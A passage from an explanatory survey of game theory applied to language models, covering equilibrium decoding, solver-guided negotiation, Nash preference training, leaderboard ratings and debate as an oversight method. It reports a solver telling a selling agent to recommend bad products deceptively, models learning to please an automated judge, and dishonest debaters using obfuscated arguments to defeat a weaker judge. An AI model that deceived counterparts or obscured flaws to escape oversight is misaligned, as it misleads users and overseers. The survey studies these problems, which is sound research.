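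Zhang and colleagues, at universities in Britain, Germany and Japan, tried to improve the game itself. In their Bayesian decoding game, the players succeed when they rank all the candidates in the same order. They can agree on any order, so four candidates give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equilibria. The method starts from the probabilities the language model assigns and penalises the players for giving the same answer different probabilities. It also requires the generator to act differently under the two labels, which rules out random play.

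Players in this game respond to each other's latest strategies instead of the average of past ones. Zhang and colleagues reported that the game settles 30 times faster, though this matters little when the older method takes a fifth of a second. Each player's reference point also moves, as in DeepMind's R-NaD, whereas the consensus game keeps it fixed. The original beliefs therefore influence the result less. In the Honolulu example, with the discriminator still held fixed, the generator would keep moving past 0.89 towards 1.

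A second stage looks for answers that seem right but may not be. It combines each answer's correctness score with a separate clarity score, and flags answers that switch between correct and incorrect as clarity gets more weight. With the larger LLaMA model, the Bayesian game scored 1.8 points higher than the consensus game on MMLU and 0.8 higher on ARC-Challenge, but 2.5 lower on RACE-High.

Two of the three researchers later helped adapt the method to questions about medical images. In *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering*, Hagen, Müller and colleagues (2026) focused on small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Their version samples up to eight answers and lets the game stop when the players disagree only about the order of near-synonyms, such as "liver" and "hepatic region".

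It raised accuracy by 3.5 and 2.2 percentage points on two test sets for a model with 2 billion parameters, and by 3.8 and 3.2 points for one with 4 billion. For the 8-billion model, one score fell by 1.2 points and the other rose by 1.2. For the 4-billion model, choosing the answer that the discriminator rated highest at the start scored higher on both sets than playing the game.

*Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) treats each word position in a text as a player in a game. A position switches to a different word if that word is more probable given all the others, and the text is an equilibrium when no position can switch to a more probable word. In one example, an early language model wrote that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the game changed the city to Madrid. Three of the four researchers were at American universities and one was at the chip company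 Qualcomm.

Every such switch makes the whole text more probable, so the process can't return to an earlier text if the probabilities are consistent with one another. Small models designed to fill in blanks beat ordinary models up to 18 times their size on some question sets. But the method needs far more computing time, and the experimenters gave every model the exact length of the reference answer. Jafari and colleagues also note that a more probable text isn't necessarily more correct.

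### DeepMind's steered conversations

The consensus game chooses between finished answers. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) applied equilibrium solvers to whole conversations. All nine researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and several had worked on the team's equilibrium algorithms.

A conversation has too many possible sentences for a solver to consider, so the team gave each player a short list of instructions. They then described the conversation as a game tree:

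1. A player chooses an instruction, such as "use a submissive tone".
2. A language model writes a message that follows it. The solver treats the exact wording as chance, like a card from a shuffled deck.
3. The other player reads the message and chooses an instruction for the reply. Players see all messages but not each other's instructions or private information.
4. At the end, another language model reads the conversation and works out each player's payoff.

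CFR, the standard algorithm for poker, solves this game and gives a probability for each instruction at each point. The program samples an instruction according to those probabilities and adds it to the language model's prompt. Unlike Cicero's planner, which chose only moves on a board, this one can also choose a manner of speaking.

The team tested the method in three settings, using Google's PaLM 2 models:

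- In meeting scheduling, each player privately values some days more than others, and the solver chooses which day to propose.
- In fruit trading, each player has private values for different fruits, and the solver chooses a tone.
- In debate, the solver chooses between appeals to logic, character and emotion, and a language model scores the result as 0 or 1.

They generated 200 games for each setting and measured CFR gain and NashConv. CFR gain is how much a player would gain by switching to the solver's advice when both models start out unguided. NashConv is how much the players could gain by abandoning the advice when both start out following it.

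| Setting | CFR gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Players gained about four times as much by taking the solver's advice as by abandoning it, so they have a reason to start using the solver and little reason to stop. In debate, a gain of 0.106 is about one extra win in ten.

These figures assume that the language models follow style instructions and score payoffs accurately. In a check of 100 debate messages, a separate model recognised the intended style in 75. The payoff judge was often within ten percent of the right answer, but the team tested it on two-message exchanges built from templates, which are easier to score than real bargaining. NashConv also covers only the strategies in the tree, so a person who tried something outside the list of instructions might exploit a guided model much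 more than the figures indicate.

The team extended the list with PSRO, which adds strategies that do well against the current equilibrium. In fruit trading, the list started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and PSRO added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. With four tones and six messages, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of instructions, and a language model must write the messages for all of them. The team tried to avoid this by training a small neural network to imitate the solver's choices. They then set up a game in which each player picks either the imitator or an unguided model as its negotiator. In equilibrium, players picked the imitator about 76 percent of the time for fruit trading but only 44 percent for scheduling, so imitating the solver did not work well for both tasks.

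### Hard to exploit is not the same as honest

The solver's advice makes negotiators harder to exploit, at least by the strategies in the tree, but it doesn't make them honest. The experiments did not measure deception, but payoffs in the fruit game come from the value of the fruit, so a player that gets a better basket by misleading its partner scores higher. At first, the equilibrium used the submissive tone most often. Gemp and colleagues suggested that this might exploit the other model by making it feel responsible or inclined to be fair. They also warned that strategic agents can exploit others, and said agents should be both rational and good for the group.

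A later negotiating agent shows how directly a solver can recommend lying. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, described an entry to a contest in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Arnold, at the Korean university KAIST, used solvers to choose the numbers and a language model to write the messages. In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether each product is good and the buyer doesn't. The solver tells the seller to recommend every good product, and to recommend bad ones with probability

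q = p(v − c) / [(1 − p)(c − u)]

where p is the chance that a product is good, v and u are the values of good and bad products to the buyer, and c is the price.

Suppose half the products are good, a good one is worth $12, a bad one $6, and the price is $10. Then q = (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 4) = ½, so the seller should recommend half the bad products. Two thirds of the recommended products are then good, and their average value is exactly $10. The buyer has no reason to refuse at that price, but would refuse if the seller lied any more often.

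The formula assumes a buyer with no memory, but real opponents remembered, and discovering one bluff could stop them from buying for the rest of the game. Arnold therefore limited bluffing in the first three rounds. When Arnold replayed past games, never bluffing did no better overall. As with the Diplomacy agents that kept contracts until betrayal was safe, the risk of losing future business reduced lying but didn't end it. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams, partly because theoretically optimal strategies did badly against opponents who didn't behave as the theory assumed.

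### After models learned to reason at length

Leading language models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An early test suggests that equilibrium-ranking helps less when a model does this. Jacob and colleagues had the larger LLaMA model write 20 worked solutions to each of a set of school maths problems. The most common final answer was right for 22.5 percent of the problems, and the answer chosen by equilibrium-ranking was right for 23.0 percent, a difference about as large as the chance variation between runs.

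The question behind the consensus game is still open. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) argues that as models produce longer reasoning, the bottleneck moves from finding solutions to checking them. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) starts from the same observation as Jacob and colleagues, that neither the generator's probabilities nor a verifier's scores are reliable enough on their own. But it combines the two by using a trained verifier to guide the reasoning and a vote among several attempts, instead of looking for an equilibrium between them.

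None of the research described here documents a commercial model that uses equilibrium-ranking or solver-steered dialogue. Zhang and colleagues wrote that prover-verifier games, a related way of training models, had contributed to OpenAI's o1, but they gave no source.

Some researchers have trained models to act strategically, as Gemp and colleagues had suggested. In *IB-RL*, ByteDance's Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a strategic conversation together, each for its own reward. They found that a model trained against a fixed partner learned that partner's quirks instead of strategies that work on others. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) used CFR to train agents for a party game about hidden identities. If such training works well enough, the model won't need a solver during the conversation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic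 failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models already tend to infer an opponent's strategy and respond to it.

Google Research has applied game theory to the conversation itself, but without aiming for an equilibrium. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that negotiate with the same partner many times. (Liu was an intern from the University of Maryland.) They proved that no single strategy is best against every partner, and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations when it was simply given the earlier ones to read.

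The method comes from fictitious play, an old learning rule in which a player responds to the average of an opponent's past behaviour. One language model reads the earlier negotiations and imitates the partner. Another suggests several strategies, tests each against the imitation, and uses the one that earns the most. This improved results over repeated negotiations without retraining.

This method naturally suits models that can spend more computing time before they reply, but the extra computation goes into predicting and outplaying a particular partner. In one of the two test games, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and when both would have made a deal anyway, every extra dollar for one comes from the other.

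## Human preferences and model rankings treated as games

Game theorists have also worked on an earlier stage, when developers train a language model to give answers that people like. This training mainly uses people's choices between pairs of answers. Public leaderboards rank finished models from the same kind of data, so a flaw in how researchers turn choices into scores affects both the training and the rankings.

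### One score per answer

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer y has a single score r(y), and people prefer y to y′ with probability

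e^(r(y)) / [e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))]

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, subject to a KL penalty of strength τ for moving away from its starting policy μ. The ideal policy follows piKL's formula from Diplomacy, with the score replacing the expected payoff. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, but it still assumes that each answer has a single score.

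### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose people comparing three answers prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent, and C to A 70 percent. No scores can fit these choices, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.69 for A, 0.55 for C and 0 for B.

| Comparison | People's choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
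|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 60% | 37% |
| C over A | 70% | 47% |

The scores reverse two of the three majority preferences. Their order follows the average win rates, which are 60 percent for A, 55 for C and 35 for B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry scores always rank answers by average win rate. With a weak KL penalty, the language model would end up giving answer A almost every time, although most people prefer C to A.

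The alternative is to treat the comparison as a game. Two players each submit an answer, a person picks one, and the winner gets 1. The majorities in the example exceed 50 percent by margins of 40 points for A over B, 10 for B over C and 20 for C over A. At equilibrium in a three-way cycle, players choose each answer with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. They therefore choose A, B and C in the ratio 10:20:40, or 1:2:4.

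Against that mix, A wins (1 × 50 + 2 × 90 + 4 × 30)/7 = 50 percent of the time, counting a match against itself as an even chance. B and C also win half the time. The mix gives C the most weight, whereas A's high average depended on its easy wins over B.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, an equilibrium must include all three. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. A reward model can fail to rank such an answer first, even without a cycle. For example, if X beats Y and Z 55 percent of the time each, and Y beats Z 95 percent of the time, then Y has the highest average win rate, but a majority prefers X to Y.

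Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. If three equal groups ranked the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people would prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The majorities in the first example are too large to arise this way. Their percentages add up to 220, but a person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the total for a group of consistent people can't exceed 200. At least a fifth of the people in that example must contradict themselves.

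Whether a random mix is a good response to a cycle depends on the question. Variety seems fair when people disagree about the best style for a poem, but when they disagree about a fact, a model that mixes its answers will sometimes give a false one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training language models towards this kind of equilibrium. All but one worked at Google DeepMind, and Rémi Munos had also worked on its proof that learning can go in circles. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person would prefer the first. The goal is the policy

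π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

The policy π* has the highest worst-case win rate against other policies. Because the game is symmetric, no other policy can beat π* more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues argued that such a policy would better reflect a divided population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each care about a different pair of answers. A reward model scores one answer slightly higher, so the trained policy gives only that answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which answer it gives. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and these proportions change only slightly when the groups' sizes do.

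Their algorithm, Nash-MD, adds the same KL penalties to the game that DeepMind used for Stratego, but keeps the reference policy μ fixed. Each round has two steps, where η is the step size:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference: π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Move towards answers that beat the blend: π_new(y) ∝ π̃(y) e^(ηP(y ≻ π̃)).

In the earlier cycle, answers A, B and C win 57, 40 and 53 percent of the time against an even mix. If they start with equal probabilities and η = 1, their probabilities after one round are 36, 30 and 34 percent. A leads at first, as it would with a reward model, but C beats A, so C does better as A becomes more common. With τ at 0.1, the equilibrium of the penalised game is 28 percent A, 20 percent B and 52 percent C. With τ at 0.01, it is 15, 27 and 58 percent, close to the proportions 1:2:4.

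The latest policy approaches the equilibrium, so unlike CFR, the method doesn't need to store or average old networks. Munos and colleagues proved that with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantee is weak in practice because with τ at 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 rounds to fall below 0.01, and the proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

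The team tried the method on summarising online posts. In the neural version, the model competes against a blend of itself and the starting model, with β setting the starting model's weight. A large version of PaLM 2 judged the summaries.

| β | Preferred to the RLHF model | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
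| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (against the starting model only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The 59.8 percent figure is the best of eight settings, so it probably overstates the method's performance. Ordinary RLHF beat the starting model 99.0 percent of the time, slightly more often than any version of Nash-MD did. Munos and colleagues said the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior, partly because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

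### Training against oneself

Running two language models against each other takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single model is enough. If both players start with the same strategy and learn by the same rule, the symmetry of the game keeps them identical, so one model can play both parts. The model generates several answers, and each answer's reward is the share of the other answers it beats. The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Research, and Gokul Swamy did most of the work as a student researcher at Google.

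They called the method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) and tested it on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. With three options and cyclic preferences, it found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a constantly retrained reward model usually settled on one option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved across a flat surface divided into wedges, where finishing in one wedge always lost to finishing in the next. Over the course of training, the robot went around in full circles, as an equilibrium requires.

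SPO was less reliable when the team reversed some preferences at random. It matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, perhaps because a reward model averages out some of the noise. Programs generated all the preferences, so the tests show that SPO can handle cycles but don't measure how often people's preferences contain them.

A Google DeepMind team found that an existing training method can already lead to the equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied identity preference optimisation (IPO), which normally trains a model on a fixed set of compared answers. They let the model generate fresh answers throughout training, with a preference model to compare them. IPO's average update then matches self-play in the penalised game, and training settles when

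π(y) ∝ μ(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

At that point, the policy is the best response to itself. The same change doesn't work for DPO in general. With only two possible answers, DPO converges to a different policy unless people are evenly split between them.

### Better answers or better benchmark scores?

Microsoft Research reported larger experiments. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, proved that an idealised version of their method approaches an equilibrium on average. The version they ran is simpler:

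1. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger OpenAI model, writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo marks all six on a scale that goes up to 6.
3. The program pairs answers that scored 5 or 6 with clearly worse ones.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the process repeats with new prompts.

Individual scores for each answer can't represent a cycle of preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A also scores higher than C. The practical version therefore loses the ability to represent cycles, which distinguished the equilibrium from ordinary preference training. Rosset and colleagues described this version as an iterative form of DPO.

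Their main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model changed over three rounds of training on about 60,000 prompts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 10.8% | 22.6% |
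| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.88 | 7.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.9% | 60.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | 1,174 | 2,228 |

Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of comparisons reached 19.5 percent on AlpacaEval, so most of the gain didn't require the new method. A larger run, with ten times as many prompts and six rounds, raised the score from 10.8 to 33.1 percent. The paper's abstract gives the starting score as 7 percent, but that figure, unlike the other two, isn't controlled for length. The MT-Bench score barely changed in the larger run, from 6.88 to 6.97.

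GPT-4 Turbo wrote example answers for the training, graded the trained model's answers, supplied the opposing answers in the test and judged the result. A model could therefore do well by learning to write answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, whether or not people would agree with those ratings.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the method at Synopsys, a chip-design software company. In runs from 2024, they raised the length-controlled score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent, above the 41.4 percent of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A weaker Mistral model rose from 6.8 to 18.4 percent, but its answers became more than five times as long.

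GPT-4o was again teacher, opponent and judge. In a separate set of runs, removing its example answers from the training cut the Llama model's score from 43.9 to 37.0 percent, erasing more than half the gain. When a larger Llama model replaced GPT-4o as judge, the student kept 62 percent of the original improvement. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, included no human judges and did not test cyclic preferences. They also cited a study in which a system that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt scored 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval.

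Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) at UCLA and Carnegie Mellon tried a version that didn't rely on a stronger teacher in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, SPPO, uses a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, which compares answers in pairs and so can represent a cycle. SPPO raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its win rate against the model's other answers. Its length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval were 28.5 percent with a Mistral model and 38.8 percent with a Llama model. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports 41.0 percent with a Llama model of the same size, after changes meant to make training more stable.

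All these language model results come from automatic judges. They show that models learned to write answers that other models prefer, which may also please people. But they don't show that an equilibrium serves a divided public better than a reward model does, which was the original argument for using an equilibrium. A direct test would collect many people's choices on contested questions, measure how often those choices form cycles, train one model with each method, and ask new people to compare the models' answers. Safety would need further tests, because people can prefer a flattering or dangerous answer.

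The 2025 textbook still treats the Bradley–Terry reward model as standard, and none of these papers documents a commercial chatbot trained to a preference equilibrium, though companies disclose too little about their 2025 and 2026 models to rule one out. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that applies the idea without retraining. It samples a set of answers, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and finds an equilibrium among them. With 20 answers there are 190 pairs to compare, so this moves much of the computation from training to use.

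### Why leaderboards can mislead

On a typical leaderboard, visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system first used for chess. Like the Bradley–Terry model, Elo assumes that one number per player explains every result, so it has the same problem with cycles.

Entering copies of a model can also change the ranking. Let A, B and C now be language models with the same win rates as before, so that A leads with an average of 60 percent. If A's developer enters a second, identical model, A's average falls to (50 + 90 + 30)/3 = 57 percent. C now meets two models that it usually beats, so its average rises to (70 + 70 + 40)/3 = 60 percent, and it takes first place even though none of the models has changed. A developer could also move a rival up or down by entering many near-copies of a model that the rival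 usually beats or loses to.

Repeated prompts have a similar effect. Suppose one model beats another on 60 percent of coding prompts but 20 percent of writing prompts. With equal numbers of each, it wins 40 percent overall. If 90 percent of the prompts are about coding, it wins 56 percent and appears to be the better model.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind showed that Elo ratings can reinforce biases in the data, whether deliberate or not. The paper was the latest of several attempts by DeepMind researchers to find a better ranking method.

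### α-Rank, voting and deviation ratings

In two-player zero-sum games, copies of a model can't distort a ranking based on an equilibrium, because the copies share the probability that a single model would get. But *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that in other games, equilibria are too hard to compute and there may be several to choose from.

*α-Rank* (2019) replaces the equilibrium with a simulation of evolution. Everyone in the simulated population starts out using the same model, A. Occasionally someone tries a different model, and if it does better against A, it tends to take over. Repeating this produces a random walk from model to model, and each model's score is the fraction of time the walk spends at that model. The parameter α sets how strongly the population favours the better model. The method works with any number of players and, as Gemp and colleagues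 explain, gives a single answer that is efficient to compute.

When α is very large, only the direction of each majority matters. In the cycle, the walk always moves from A to C, from C to B, and from B to A, so each model scores one third, as rock, paper and scissors do in the paper's example. If a copy of A is added, the walk can move from B to either version of A, so it leaves B twice as fast. The scores become 40 percent for C and 20 percent each for B, A and the copy.

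*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the models, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. This avoids adding up scores that aren't comparable, such as a percentage on a maths test and a mark out of ten for an essay. Evaluators choose a rule for its proven properties. Under some rules, for example, if two sets of tasks separately produce the same winner, combining them won't change it. Some rules also limit the effect of adding copies of a model. But when each prompt gets a vote, a thousand near-identical coding questions can still swing the result.

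*Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents the first rating method for games of any kind, with any number of players, in which adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings. The method uses coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser form of correlated equilibrium. For each model, it calculates how much a player would gain on average by always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium's recommendations. In an equilibrium, no such gain is above zero. The method selects the equilibrium that gives players the strongest reasons not to deviate, and each model's gain there is its rating. A copy has the same gain as the original, so it gets the same rating and doesn't change the others.

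This table applies the methods to the same three models, with equal numbers of votes for each pair.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| Average win rate, with a copy of A | 57% | 27% | 60% |
| Equilibrium share, with or without the copy | 14% in total | 29% | 57% |
| α-Rank | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| α-Rank, with a copy of A | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Deviation rating, with or without the copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

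The three models have equal deviation ratings because always choosing any one of them gains nothing against the equilibrium mix. A fourth model that won only 20 percent of its games against each of them would get a rating of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. There is no best model in a cycle, though a large group of tied models may disappoint a company that wants to advertise first place.

Liu and colleagues turned evaluation for language model leaderboards into a three-player game that includes the choice of prompts as well as the competing models. Adding copies of a prompt gives no player a new option, so it shouldn't change the ratings. This could matter for safety testing, because a few prompts about dangerous requests would count for little in an average dominated by coding questions.

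Liu and colleagues reported that their ratings were intuitive and gave insight into how the leading models compete. This is modest evidence, because there is no independently correct ranking of general-purpose models to check against. The protection against copies is mathematical and doesn't depend on intuition, but it can't correct for voters who reward the wrong qualities. If voters consistently prefer confident falsehoods to careful answers, all of these methods will rank the models that produce such falsehoods higher.

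## Debate between AI systems as an oversight method

Training a language model on people's preferences works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. One idea is to have two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. The argument is a zero-sum game, and game theorists and safety researchers have worked on it together, mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind. (DeepMind's solver-steered conversations also included debates, but their aim was to win, whatever the truth.)

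### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI, set out the original debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems read a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn by self-play. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

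Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every fact about the two places.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar loses to an honest opponent, and lying cannot be part of an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They said only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

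"AI safety via debate" proves a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which the judge is a fast computer program and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. To defend this, she also states how many there are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The theorem shows that debates like this can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time.

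"AI safety via debate" (2018) tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The debaters couldn't fake pixels, a safeguard that is missing when debaters argue in English and can easily make false statements.

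### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the prime-counting game only if he can work out which half is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges. Christiano had co-written the original proposal, and the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI.

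Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,024 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. Bob knows this but not which one it is, so his chance of challenging the right one is 1 in 1,024. If Alice splits the ranges further, he has to guess again. Questioning her won't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Alice can make this false argument with almost no effort, but to find the flaw Bob would have to factor the number, which neither of them can do.

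The judge can't just side with the doubter, because Bob could dishonestly insist that a correct 1,024-step proof from Alice contains a mistake somewhere. Whether Bob is honest or not, nearly every step that the judge checks turns out to be fine.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect arguments based on factoring to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust them. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. These were much harder to tell from honest arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem.

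### Doubly-efficient debate

One way around the problem is to make Alice write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind by then, studied this version of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist, had co-written DeepMind's proof that learning can cycle.

Alice writes out a complete argument in steps that a patient person could check. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

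| Party | What it may compute |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | Roughly T log T steps |
| Dishonest debater | Anything, with no limit |
| Judge | A short check whose length grows with log T, plus a fixed number of human judgements |

When human judgements are always consistent, the theorem guarantees that the honest side wins. An argument with a million steps then needs no more human judgement than one with a thousand. In the factoring example, Alice can't make her obfuscated argument because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long.

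The method rules out many honest arguments because it covers only problems where someone can write out the whole argument in a form that humans can check. A powerful AI system may know things for which no such argument of reasonable length exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem.

People also disagree with one another, so a second theorem treats human judgements as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because she expects three quarters of people to find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least 60 percent of such debates, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

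The second theorem applies only when small errors don't add up. If the probabilities of all the human judgements shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². When every step of a long argument matters, K can be as large as T, and the method saves nothing. Even with K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

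Both theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. They also treat those judgements as the standard of truth, so they do not guarantee correct answers to questions that most people get wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with obfuscation without making Alice write everything out. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were at Google DeepMind, and Irving was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The other three authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin.

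Their debate gives the two sides different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

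In each round, Alice scores if Bob's estimate for a claim conflicts, in the direction she predicted, with his estimates for its parts. In the last round, a human judgement replaces those estimates. Later rounds count for more.

Suppose Alice's argument has four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the four is false and gives each a 75 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75 percent is too low, and a person checks whether the subclaim is true. It is true three times in four, and she then gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Otherwise she loses 0.75. Her average gain is ¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because sensible probabilities are enough to stop Alice from gaining from it on average.

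If all four subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.25 every time against the same estimates. But if her argument needs 1,000 subclaims to all be true, Bob can say that one is false and give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Alice's reward for honesty is then only 0.001, even though she is completely right.

The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the argument that needs all 1,000 subclaims, ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

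If the debate goes d levels deep, an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. A Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can hold any prover's average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

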